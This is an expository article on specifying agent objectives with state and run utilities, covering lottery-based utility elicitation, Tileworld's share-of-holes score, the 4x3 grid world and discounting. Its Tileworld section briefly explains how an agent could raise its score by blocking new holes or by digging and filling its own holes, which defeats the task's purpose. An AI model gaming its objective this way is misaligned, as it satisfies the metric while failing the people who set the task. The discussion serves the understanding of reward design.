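# Scoring whole runs or single states: utility functions for agents, the long-term view, and the difficulty of obtaining the numbers

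## Two ways to tell an agent what to do: scoring states and scoring runs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a computer system that acts on its own in some environment to meet objectives set by someone else. Agents range from very simple ones, such as thermostats, to more demanding ones, such as a space probe that must deal with a fault before its ground crew can answer. *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024) describes the most direct way to tell an agent what to do, which is to write a program for it to execute. The agent then does exactly what the program prescribes, but the designer has to think through every step beforehand, and the agent cannot respond properly to circumstances the designer did not foresee.

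The alternative is to tell the agent what to achieve and leave the method open. Designers often do this with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent's task is to make the number as high as it can. The designer can score each state, meaning a complete description of the agent's environment at one moment, or each run, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions from start to end. Michael Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, which courses in Bucharest, Freiburg and Liverpool follow, presents scoring runs as a way to fix a weakness in scoring states. It then raises two objections to utilities of any kind.

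### The agent, its environment and the run

Wooldridge's model has few parts. At each moment the environment is in one of a finite set E of states, and the agent has a set Ac of actions. The environment starts in a state e₀, the agent chooses an action α₀, the environment responds with a state e₁, the agent chooses again, and so on. A run is the record of this exchange:

e₀ –α₀→ e₁ –α₁→ e₂ –α₂→ … → eᵤ

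R is the set of all such finite sequences. The subset Rᴬᶜ contains the sequences that end with an action, to which the environment has yet to respond, and the subset Rᴱ contains those that end with a state.

The environment's behaviour is a function τ: Rᴬᶜ → 2ᴱ, where 2ᴱ is the collection of all sets of states. It takes a run that ends with an action and returns the set of states that could come next. This set can contain several states, so the same action can have different results on different occasions, and the agent does not know in advance which will occur. Because τ takes the whole run, earlier events can affect what happens now. For example, a door's hinge might give way at the hundredth opening, when the state records only whether the door is open or shut. When τ returns the empty set, the run has ended.

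An agent is a function Ag: Rᴱ → Ac that takes a run ending in a state and returns the next action. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) point out in *Intelligent Agents* that an agent may therefore act differently when it reaches the same state by different routes. Wooldridge calls an agent purely reactive if it responds only to the present state, as a thermostat responds only to the present temperature. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) note in *Abstract Architectures for Agents* that one can rewrite every purely reactive agent as a function on runs, but the reverse is usually impossible.

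Wooldridge's earlier chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a narrower kind of environment, in which the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. This is close to the Markov decision process, the model that most work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) assumes. A Markov decision process specifies the probability of every next state, given the current state and action, and a step reward, which is a number the agent earns at that step. The score of a run is the sum of its step rewards, often with a discount factor that shrinks the later ones. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it can meet. It is much the same as Wooldridge's function Ag, except that a policy may also choose at random.

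The two kinds of environment are less different than they seem. Suppose the designer includes the number of past openings in the state of the door with the failing hinge. Once the present state and action are known, the door's earlier history then adds no information about its next state, though the set of states is larger.

### A number for each state, or a number for each run

A state utility is a function u: E → ℝ that assigns a real number to each state. The agent's job is to bring about states with high numbers. But an agent passes through many states in a run, and the function doesn't specify the value of the whole run. Wooldridge and colleagues list four candidates for that value: the lowest utility of any state on the run, the highest, the sum and the average.

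The choice among these ways of combining state utilities can change which run scores higher. Suppose one run passes through three states with utilities 1, 9 and 2, and another through five states with a utility of 3 each. The longer run has the higher minimum (3 against 1) and the higher sum (15 against 12), but the shorter run has the higher maximum (9 against 3) and the higher average (4 against 3). So a designer who has scored every state must still choose how to combine the scores to specify the task.

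All four rules also ignore order. Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel in the mailroom and then bring it to an office, and the state records only where the robot is. Going from the corridor to the mailroom and then the office produces the same set of states as going from the corridor to the office and then the mailroom. The lowest value, the highest, the sum and the average are therefore the same for both runs, whatever numbers the designer chose, although only the first run delivers the parcel. This illustrates the textbook's point that a long-term view is difficult to specify through individual states. Discounting later states, which Wooldridge and colleagues mention as a possible fix, does make order count, but only by giving later states less weight.

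A run utility is a function u: R → ℝ that assigns a number directly to each complete run, so the designer needs no rule for combining the scores of states. For example, it can assign 1 to the run that delivers the parcel and 0 to the other run. Wooldridge and colleagues write that this approach takes an "inherently long term view" and that variants can incorporate the probabilities of different states. Nebel and colleagues make the same two claims. Leuştean considers run utilities appropriate for agents that must operate independently over long periods.

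The claim about the long-term view holds in a limited sense, since scoring runs makes such a view possible but the designer still has to supply it. Any state utility, together with a rule for combining the scores, such as adding them up, yields a run utility. Run utilities can therefore express everything that state utilities can, and in the parcel example they express more. But a run utility can also be very short-sighted, such as a function that gives each run the utility of the first state after the start and ignores the rest.

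The claim also conflicts somewhat with the definition of a run. Leuştean describes the interaction of agent and environment as usually non-terminating, yet defines a run as a finite sequence, and Nebel and colleagues assume that every run of a system terminates. Under these definitions, an agent that never stops never completes a run that can be scored. The designer then has to divide the agent's operation into episodes or extend the definition to infinite sequences, which Wooldridge allowed for in the earlier chapter.

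The two objections appear in the slides, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, that accompany Wooldridge's textbook. One is a question that the slides credit to the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman: "Where do the numbers come from?" The other is that people don't think in terms of utilities and so find it hard to specify tasks in them. The slides then concede that the approach works well in certain scenarios. As stated, both objections apply to state utilities and run utilities.

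### Where numbers can come from: preferences between lotteries

Decision theory's standard answer to Cheeseman's question, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s, is that the numbers come from preferences between gambles. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) restates the argument as groundwork for studying agents that make many decisions in a row.

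A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choices when results are uncertain. Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z, and must choose between y for certain and a coin toss between x and z. The ranking doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't include how much better x is than y. We also need to know the person's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, so the coin toss is the lottery ½x + ½z. A prize in a lottery may itself be a lottery, and ordinary probability arithmetic then reduces the whole to a single lottery.

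Von Neumann and Morgenstern place four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, finds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then there is some probability p at which the lottery pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M.
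- Independence: if L is at least as good as M, it remains so after one mixes both with N in the same proportion, and the reverse also holds, provided that the mixture leaves L and M some chance.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining a coin that has already landed but that nobody has seen. A person chooses L or M, and gets their choice if the coin shows tails but N if it shows heads. The choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so it should follow the person's preference between L and M.

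The theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them in a particular way: the utility of a lottery equals its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes with each weighted by its probability. In symbols,

u(Σ p(x)x) = Σ p(x)u(x).

An agent that always picks the lottery with the highest expected utility then picks what the person prefers.

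The proof constructs the utility function, and we can use the same steps to find the numbers. If a person ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as a, b, c and d, we can set u(a) = 1 and u(d) = 0. By continuity, some probability p makes the person indifferent between b for certain and a lottery that yields a with probability p and d otherwise. If the person names 0.8, then u(b) = 0.8. A similar question about c might give u(c) = 0.3. We can then work out preferences the person was never asked about. An even chance of b or d has an expected utility of 0.4, so this person should prefer it to c for certain.

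The best and worst outcomes could have any two values instead of 1 and 0, as long as the best gets the higher one, because the theorem fixes the utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point. For example, multiplying every utility above by 10 and adding 5 gives the four outcomes 15, 13, 8 and 5. The even chance of b or d then has an expected utility of 9, which is still higher than the 8 for c. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers in the same way. It therefore makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another because its number is twice as high, but comparisons between differences stay the same after the conversion.

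*Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives two reasons to find the result surprising. Preferences may seem too multifaceted for a single number, and one might not expect to be able to combine values with probabilities at all. Weighting amounts of money by their probabilities does not match people's preferences. Most people would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss between two million and nothing, although the average payment is the same. Utilities can be combined with probabilities because the questions used to measure them already include probabilities.

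This construction also gives the numbers a meaning, addressing one of the two questions in *Utility Theory*, a decision-theory lecture from the University of Toronto, which asks where values come from and what they mean. An outcome has a utility of 0.8 if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. The number need not measure happiness. The Big Questions' *What Is It Like to Talk Batty?* (2012) corrects this common misconception, explaining that the theorem implies only that people act as if they had assigned numbers to outcomes and weighted them by probability.

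That partly answers the objection that people do not think in utilities, since they do not have to if their choices satisfy the axioms. But Wooldridge's complaint was about specifying tasks. A designer who wants to hand a task to an agent still needs the actual numbers, and to get them, someone has to answer the questions about lotteries consistently.

It may also be unclear who that someone should be. For a system that recommends medical treatment, Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, list the patient, the doctor, the payer, the system's provider and society at large among the candidates. People still make trade-offs when they decline to state them. Discussing how much to spend on making schools safe against earthquakes, Poole and Mackworth observe that many decision makers are reluctant to weigh money against children's lives explicitly,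 and that they tend to undervalue the lives when they don't.

### The same theorem for runs, and the number of scores

None of the four axioms depends on what the outcomes are, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer scoring states to scoring runs, or the reverse. If the outcomes are states, the theorem yields a state utility. If they are runs, a lottery is a set of possible runs with their probabilities, and the theorem yields a run utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh confirm that the theorem applies to all finite runs of a Markov-type environment without any additional assumption. They assume that the set of outcomes is countable, meaning that its members can be listed one after another, and the set of finite runs is countable if the sets of states and actions are.

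They also name two drawbacks. The theorem treats each run as a separate item, so the score of one run gives no information about the score of another, even if the two differ in only one step. The best policy for such scores must also, in general, take account of the agent's whole past.

The first of these drawbacks makes Cheeseman's question much harder. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, each step has 40 possible continuations, because the agent takes one of 4 actions and the environment then moves to one of 10 states. From a fixed starting state, there are therefore 40⁵ = 102.4 million possible runs of five steps to score, while scoring states takes only 10 numbers.

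With the lottery questions described above, the designer fixes the best and worst items and asks one question about each of the others. Scoring the states takes 8 questions, and scoring the runs takes 102,399,998. At one answer per second, without a break, the runs would take more than three years. Doubling the length of a run to 10 steps squares the number of runs, to about 10¹⁶.

These figures are upper limits, because an environment may rule out many sequences. If every action has a single guaranteed result, only 4⁵ = 1,024 runs remain, which is still about a hundred times the number of states. Rewarding each step takes more numbers than scoring states but fewer than scoring runs. A Markov decision process with one reward for each combination of state, action and next state needs 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers, however long the run. Whether those 400 rewards can replace 102.4 million run scores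 depends on the designer's preferences between runs, and the four axioms do not guarantee that they can.

In practice, designers would rarely fill in such a list. They usually write a formula that scores any run from a few of its features, such as how many parcels arrived or how long the robot took. This is less work, but they must still justify which features they chose and how much weight each one gets.

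## Tileworld: scoring a run by the share of holes filled

Tileworld is a simulated world for testing agents whose surroundings change while they think and act. Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented it in *Introducing the Tileworld* as a way to compare agent designs by experiment. The world is a grid containing tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent moves up, down, left or right, pushes adjacent tiles, and scores by filling holes with them. Holes appear and disappear at random, so a hole may vanish while the agent is pushing a tile towards it, or a more convenient one may open nearby.

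Wooldridge and colleagues use Tileworld to show where utilities might come from. They score a run r with the formula

u(r) = (number of holes filled in r) / (number of holes that appeared in r).

Any run can be scored from just two counts: the number of holes the agent filled, divided by the number that appeared during the run. The score ranges from 0 if the agent filled none to 1 if it filled them all.

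The formula is only a partial answer to Cheeseman's question. An agent that maximises expected utility with these numbers is indifferent between filling five of ten holes for certain and a coin toss between filling all ten and filling none. The designer may not be indifferent. If they would give up the certain five only for at least a 0.7 chance of all ten, they should give half the holes a utility of 0.7, not 0.5. The formula supplies numbers quickly, but checking that they are right requires asking the designer about lotteries like these.

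### Keeping to a plan or thinking again

An agent in a changing world must decide how often to reconsider its plans. Reconsidering takes time, but an agent that never does it may head for a hole that has already disappeared. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this choice in a simplified Tileworld, comparing "bold" agents, which carry out a whole plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider before every step. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), the bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds and the cautious agents in fast-changing ones.

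Later experiments suggest that this summary leaves out an important factor, how long planning takes. Ten years after the original study, Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* reported a similar comparison in a version without tiles, where the agent only has to reach a hole to score. It measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved. Every hole was worth 10 points, so if that maximum includes every hole that appeared, effectiveness is the same as the textbook's share of holes filled.

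Schut and Wooldridge varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 time-steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time-steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a speed of about 28. When planning took 4 time-steps, the cautious agent's score fell the most, because it made a new plan after every step.

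They also built an adaptive agent that decides when to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a cell on the grid by the number of holes it estimates have appeared since it last reconsidered. It keeps going if its target is nearer than the result and reconsiders otherwise. For example, with an average distance of 12 and three new holes, it keeps going only if its target is less than 4 steps away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both of the others at every speed.

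When planning was slow, the adaptive agent was only about as effective as the bold one. Schut and Wooldridge still rate it higher because it took far fewer actions, which the share of holes filled doesn't measure. A designer who wants an agent to take fewer actions has to include their number in the utility function.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested commitment to plans in a richer Tileworld. Her agents had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole's. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent had a higher average effectiveness than the least committed one at every rate, and its advantage was greatest at moderate rates.

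At the slowest and fastest rates the difference was not statistically significant. In the slowest world scores varied widely, because events sometimes allowed the agent to complete every task. In the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything. The difference peaked at intermediate rates, which Pollack attributes to two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does each opportunity that a committed agent ignores.

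These findings conflict with the simple rule that caution works best in fast worlds. Thinking took time in Pollack's experiments, but the crossover at a speed of 28 occurred when planning took no time. This difference probably explains much of the conflict. The tasks also differed, and Tileworld is deliberately artificial. Pollack defends this as trading realism for control, but *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* counts Tileworld among the test worlds with too few features that are easy to isolate and measure.

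In these experiments, a bold agent that walks past a newly opened hole may seem to be making a mistake, and only the score for the whole run shows whether its persistence helped. Schut and Wooldridge used that score to judge their adaptive agent, but they guided its steps with a state utility, which is higher the closer the agent is to the hole it is heading for.

### Why points for each hole do not give the share

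Scoring a run by the share of holes filled can rank runs differently from giving the agent a point for each hole it fills. Suppose four holes appear in one run and the agent fills two, while ten appear in another and it fills three. The first run scores higher by share, 0.5 against 0.3, although the agent earns more points in the second.

The designer could try to fix this by deducting points whenever a hole appears. Let a be the points for filling a hole and b the deduction for each new hole. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the first run scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and the second scores 3 − 2 = 1, which is the order we want. But no choice of a and b works for all runs:

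- Filling 1 hole of 2 and filling 2 of 4 give the same share. So a − 2b must equal 2a − 4b, which means that a = 2b.
- Filling 1 hole of 4 and filling 2 of 8 also give the same share. So a − 4b must equal 2a − 8b, which means that a = 4b.

Both conditions hold only if a and b are zero, and then every run gets the same score.

Giving a fixed number of points for each filled hole fails because a hole's value depends on how many holes appear in the whole run, including those still to come. If the agent fills the first hole, that adds 1 to the share when no others appear, but only 0.1 when nine more do. The grid can look the same in both cases when the agent fills the hole, so no single number for that state is right for both.

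Which of two futures is better can also depend on the agent's past. Suppose that in one future, one more hole appears and the agent fills it, while in the other, four more appear and it fills three. If the agent has so far filled none of four holes, the second future is better, with a final share of 3/8 against 1/5. If it has filled all four, the first is better, with 5/5 against 7/8. Sums of step rewards cannot rank the futures this way unless the state records the relevant history.

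If two agents face exactly the same holes, the one that fills more also has the higher share, but the share and the number of holes filled can rank agents differently when the number of holes varies by chance. Suppose a run is equally likely to have two holes or ten. One agent fills both holes in the first case and four in the second, so it averages a share of 0.7 and three holes filled. Another fills one hole in the first case and six in the second, averaging a share of 0.55 and 3.5 holes filled. The average share favours the first agent because it gives a run with two holes as much weight as a run with ten.

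### Writing the past into the state

A designer who wants to score states can still use the share, by adding two counters to the state. Let f be the number of holes filled so far, n the number that have appeared, and g the rest of the state, meaning the grid and everything on it. The enlarged state is (g, f, n), and its utility is

v(g, f, n) = f/n.

The designer then scores only the last state of the run. That state's two counters contain the final totals, so the score equals the share of holes filled. This works because the state now includes the facts about the past that the score depends on.

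With the counters, one can even calculate the share by adding up step rewards. Each step's reward is the change in f/n, which starts at 0. The table shows a run in which four holes appear and the agent fills two.

| Event | f | n | Share so far | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hole appears | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent fills a hole | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| A hole appears | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
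| A hole appears | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| The agent fills a hole | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| A hole appears | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | −1/6 |

The rewards add up to 1/2, the share for the whole run. Filling a hole earns 1 the first time and 1/3 the second time, so the reward depends on the counters as well as on what the agent does. With a discount factor, the total would no longer match the final share.

The same method works for any run utility. At the extreme, each state contains the entire run so far, so the last state is the complete run and the designer can assign it that run's utility. Run utilities can therefore express more tasks than state utilities only if the set of states is fixed beforehand and the designer can't enlarge the states to hold more information.

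But if each state records everything, the designer's list of states is at least as long as the list of runs it replaces. In the earlier example with 102.4 million possible runs, there would be just as many possible last states, and just over 105 million states once we include the shorter runs leading up to them.

Usually a summary of the past is enough. The designer needs a starting value for the summary, a rule for updating it after each step, and a utility for each combination of ordinary state and summary. The summary must preserve every difference that could still affect the score. Two runs that have reached the same ordinary state with the same summary must therefore get the same score, whether both stop there or both continue in the same way.

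This condition is why Tileworld needs two counters. Remembering only the current share is not enough, because filling 1 hole of 2 and filling 2 of 4 both give 0.5, but after one more unfilled hole the shares are 1/3 and 2/5. Other tasks need less memory. The robot that must visit the mailroom before the office needs only one yes-or-no entry for whether it has collected the parcel, which at most doubles the number of states. When a fixed, finite set of memory values is enough, a simple machine called a finite automaton can keep the record.

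The two counters increase the number of states more. If up to 10 holes can appear, there are 66 possible pairs of f and n, because f can never exceed n. With up to 250 holes, there are 31,626 pairs. Each pair can in principle occur with many different grids, so the number of states may grow by a factor nearly as large as the number of pairs.

This adds little work for the designer, since f/n scores all the new states at once. It mainly adds work for an agent that has to calculate or learn what to do in each state. Wooldridge and colleagues account for a machine's limits by defining a bounded optimal agent, which has the highest expected utility among the agents that the machine can run. If the extra memory makes the ideal agent too large for the machine, a less complete agent may be the best available.

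Choosing an action may take less memory than scoring the run. In ordinary Tileworld the agent cannot affect how many holes appear, so the holes it has already filled add the same amount to its expected share whatever it does next. It can therefore ignore f when choosing an action, although f is still needed to compute the score at the end. Memory can also help an agent for reasons unrelated to scoring. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, study an agent that must find its way from home to food each day while the food and the barriers may move. Its memory helps it find the food, whereas the counters in Tileworld record how well the agent has done.

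### When no holes appear

The share is undefined for a run in which no hole appears, because the formula divides zero by zero. The textbook's explanation of the extreme scores doesn't settle the value, since the agent has filled every hole there was, which should score 1, and also filled none, which should score 0. This is unlikely to matter in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, where a new hole appeared at least every 240 time-steps in trials of 15,000. For shorter runs, the designer needs an extra rule to cover this case.

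Suppose half of all runs have no holes, and the agent fills half the holes in each of the others. Its average share is 0.75 if an empty run scores 1, 0.25 if it scores 0, and 0.5 if the designer leaves empty runs out. This choice affects agents' averages, but it can change their ranking only if the agents influence whether holes appear.

A more serious problem arises if an agent can prevent holes from appearing. An agent that fills the first hole and then prevents any more scores 1, while an agent that lets ten holes appear and fills nine scores only 0.9. Whether this is a fault depends on what the holes stand for. Preventing potholes in a road is good work, but if the holes are customers' orders, a robot that fills one order and blocks all the others gets a perfect score while defeating the purpose of the task.

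The share can also reward an agent for making holes. An agent that has filled one hole of four could dig four more beside some tiles and fill them all, raising its share from 1/4 to 5/8. Counting filled holes instead would not solve this, since the agent would earn another point for every hole it dug and filled. Researchers avoid both problems in Tileworld by setting the rates at which holes appear and not letting the agent change them. Outside such a test world, the designer could calculate the share using only the holes that would have appeared without the agent's interference. But the number of such holes isn't part of the run, so the designer would have to estimate it from a model of the environment.

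## A robot on a small grid: how each kind of score handles the long term

In Tileworld, no fixed number of points per hole gives the same score as the share of holes filled. Most research on agents scores a run more simply, by adding up what the agent earns at each step. The usual teaching example is the grid with four columns and three rows in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook.

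A robot starts in the bottom left square, (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. It can move up, down, left or right, and a wall fills the square (2,2). The run ends when the robot reaches the top right corner, (4,3), which is worth +1, or the square just below it, (4,2), which is worth −1. Every other square is worth −0.04, so the robot loses a little with every step.

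If every move succeeds, the robot can reach the exit by going up twice and then right three times. Wooldridge and colleagues score this route at 0.84, which is 1 for the exit minus 0.04 for each of the four squares on the way. Russell and Norvig also subtract 0.04 for the starting square, giving 0.80. Since every run starts there, this lowers all scores equally and never changes which run is better. Going right twice, up twice and right once more is just as short and scores the same.

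### When moves can go wrong

In the slippery version of the grid, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and at right angles to it with probability 0.1 on each side. A robot that bumps into a wall stays where it is. The five moves of the first route all succeed with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. The robot could also reach the +1 exit by slipping round the other side of the wall, with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00008. A robot that blindly follows the five-move list therefore reaches the exit only about a third of the time. It needs a policy, which gives a move for every square where it might end up.

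The best policy is the one whose possible runs have the highest expected utility. To find it, one can calculate a long-term value U(s) for each square s, which is the score the robot can expect from there onwards if it always acts as well as possible. On this grid the values satisfy

U(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′),

where R(s) is the reward for the square itself and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to square s′. This is a form of the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. An algorithm called value iteration starts with arbitrary values, such as zero everywhere, and applies the equation to all squares repeatedly until the values settle.

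The starting square has a value of 0.705, about 0.095 less than the 0.80 the robot gets when every move succeeds, because the robot sometimes slips. The values also explain why the best policy goes left from (3,1) and takes the long way round the wall to the +1 exit. The short way goes up through (3,2), right beside the −1 exit. The squares that a move left can lead to have an average value of 0.651, weighted by probability, against 0.632 for a move up.

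### How much depends on the step cost

That choice depends on the −0.04. Russell and Norvig work out how the best policy changes if the exits keep their values and only the reward for the other squares varies:

| Reward for each ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the other |
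| −0.04 | Take the long way round from (3,1) |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if this means walking into a wall repeatedly |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Several other policies are best in the ranges between these. The changes are sudden because the expected score of any fixed policy is a straight-line function of the step reward, a result students are asked to prove in the chapter's online exercises, also titled *Making Complex Decisions*. The expected score equals the probability of reaching the +1 exit, minus the probability of reaching the −1 exit, plus the step reward times the expected number of ordinary squares visited. A cautious policy is more likely to reach the +1 exit but visits more squares, so its line is steeper, and the best policy changes where two lines cross.

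This makes Cheeseman's question about where the numbers come from more pressing. A designer who picks −0.09 instead of −0.04, perhaps without much thought, gets a robot that takes the dangerous shortcut. But this number is fairly easy to check. Shifting 1% of probability from the +1 exit to the −1 exit lowers the expected score by 0.02, which equals the penalty for half a step at −0.04 per step, or for two steps at −0.01. The designer can decide how many extra steps the robot should take to avoid a 1% chance of the wrong exit, then divide 0.02 by that number to get the penalty per step. This is a lottery question like the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses.

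### Other ways to combine the same squares

Adding up the rewards is one of the four rules described earlier for combining state utilities. Suppose one run passes through states worth 6 and 6, and another through states worth 0, 0, 0, 0 and 24. The first run scores higher on the minimum (6 against 0) and the average (6 against 4.8), while the second scores higher on the sum (24 against 12) and the maximum (24 against 6).

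Each rule suits some tasks. The minimum makes sense for a machine whose temperature must never leave a safe range, and the maximum for a search in which only the best find counts. On the grid, however, all the rules except the sum have faults:

- With the minimum, every run that reaches the +1 exit scores −0.04, but so does a run that just wanders about, so the robot has no reason to reach the exit.
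- With the maximum, a slow run to the +1 exit scores as much as a fast one, and falling into the −1 exit is no worse than wandering.
- With the average, a robot bound for the −1 exit does better if it wanders first. Visiting 5 ordinary squares before the exit gives an average of −0.2, and visiting 20 gives about −0.09.

The sum gives those last two runs −1.2 and −1.8, so wandering makes the score worse, as the designer intended.

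### Discounting

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a run with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on scores

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives 22 steps from now is worth 100 × 0.9²² = 9.85, less than a reward of 10 now. If it arrives after 21 steps, it is worth 10.94. With a factor of 0.99, the larger reward is worth more for delays of up to 229 steps. In the earlier comparison, the run that ends with 24 scores higher than the run with two sixes only if the factor is above about 0.82.

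*Decision Processes*, part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives two common interpretations of the discount factor. It can represent an interest rate, with a factor of 0.9 per year corresponding to interest of about 11%, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11. It can also be the probability that the agent survives to the next step, so a later reward counts for less because the agent may never receive it. A designer who knows the real interest rate or failure rate can use it to help choose the factor.

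The discount factor can decide the outcome even if nobody intended it to. One of the online exercises on Russell and Norvig's chapter asks for which discount factors an agent should accept lasting losses for an immediate gain, and compares the choice to dumping pollutants into a lake. Suppose dumping earns 50 points at once and loses 1 on each of the next 100 steps. The plain sum is −50, so an agent that doesn't discount won't dump. With a factor of 0.98, the later losses total 42.5 instead of 100, so dumping has a net gain of 7.5. The agent refuses to dump only if the factor is above about 0.984.

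A discount factor close to 1 also requires more computing. By a formula Russell and Norvig derive, 73 rounds of value iteration are enough to bring every value within 1% of the largest possible reward when the factor is 0.9. The number rises to 986 for a factor of 0.99 and about 12,200 for 0.999. These are worst-case guarantees, and value iteration often finds a good policy much sooner. On the 4×3 grid with a factor of 0.9, the policy is already optimal after four rounds, although one value is still off by 0.46.

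### Koopmans's argument for discounting

Economic theory offers some support for multiplying by the same factor at every step, which may otherwise seem arbitrary. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans showed that a preference for earlier satisfaction follows from a few simple conditions on preferences between endless sequences of consumption. The most important condition is stationarity. If two sequences begin with the same item, removing that item and moving everything else one period earlier must not change the preference between them.

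Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state the conditions precisely. Let (a, x) be the sequence that starts with a and continues with the sequence x. The two central conditions are:

- Stationarity: (a, x) is at least as good as (a, y) if and only if x is at least as good as y.
- Independence of the first two periods: (a, b, x) is at least as good as (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) is at least as good as (c, d, y). What happens later does not affect trade-offs between today and tomorrow.

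In outline, the argument has three steps. First, the two conditions, together with some continuity, make the utility of a sequence a sum with a separate term for each period, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …

Second, when two sequences share their first item, the first terms cancel, so the preference between them depends only on v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …. By stationarity, the preference must be the same if the rest of each sequence starts today, when it depends on v₁(x₂) + v₂(x₃) + …. The two sums always rank sequences the same way only if each period's function is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor γ, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking. So v₂ is γv₁, v₃ is γ²v₁, and so on, which is the discounting formula.

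Third, γ must be less than 1. If it were 1, adding a single bonus today to a small constant income that lasts forever would make the sequence better. But any permanent rise in the income, however small, would eventually add up to more than the bonus, so no constant income would be exactly as good as the sequence with the bonus. Bleichrodt and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every sequence have an equally good constant one. They also correct some technical errors in Koopmans's work, which never specified the set of sequences it covered and unintentionally required utility to be bounded.

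Russell and Norvig summarise the result by writing that stationarity leaves only two coherent ways to score a sequence, the plain sum and the discounted sum. Stationarity alone is not enough, because an agent whose discount factor depended on its current state would also satisfy it. The independence condition is needed to exclude such an agent. Poole and Mackworth call the full set of assumptions "quite strong" because they exclude items that are worth more, or less, in combination; for example, a left shoe today is worth more if the right shoe arrives tomorrow.

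Many reasonable run utilities fail these conditions. Scoring a run by its maximum violates stationarity, for example. If two runs both start with a 10, and one continues with a 3 and the other with a 7, they score the same. Without the 10, the second run scores higher. Scoring a Tileworld run by the share of holes filled also violates stationarity, because the better of two futures depends on how many holes the agent has already filled.

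People's own preferences often violate stationarity too. Under this condition, as Fonseca explains in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, anyone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Someone who would take the one apple today but wait the extra day next month violates it. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that such findings led economists to develop other models, such as hyperbolic discounting. So Koopmans's result shows what a designer commits to by discounting, but it gives no reason to think that the designer's preferences meet its conditions.

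The argument so far applies to sequences whose items are certain. Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, extend it to sequences with uncertain items and find that a stronger version of stationarity leads to discounted expected utility. Further axioms determine whether step rewards can replace a given set of run scores in an uncertain environment.

### Runs that never end

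Discounting also solves a practical problem. If a run never ends, the sum of its rewards may be infinite. An endless series of 1s then has the same total as an endless series of 100s, although the second is clearly better. This happens to the robot on the grid when ordinary squares have a positive reward. Every policy that avoids both exits earns an infinite total, so we can't use the totals to compare these policies.

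If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the score stays finite because it is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, or 10 times for a factor of 0.9. The plain sum also stays finite if the agent is certain to reach an end state eventually, as the robot is under the best policy for a step reward of −0.04.

Another option is the average reward per step over the long run. Suppose the starting square is worth 0.1 and the other ordinary squares 0.01. The totals are all infinite, but the average is highest for a robot that stays at the start as much as it can. However, rewards received in a finite stretch of time don't affect the average. In Poole and Mackworth's example, receiving 1,000,000 and then 1 at every step has the same average as receiving 0 and then 1 at every step. On the original grid, the robot earns nothing more after it leaves. If we treat the run as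 continuing forever with rewards of 0, both exits have an average of 0, so a robot that maximised this average would be indifferent between the +1 exit and the −1 exit.

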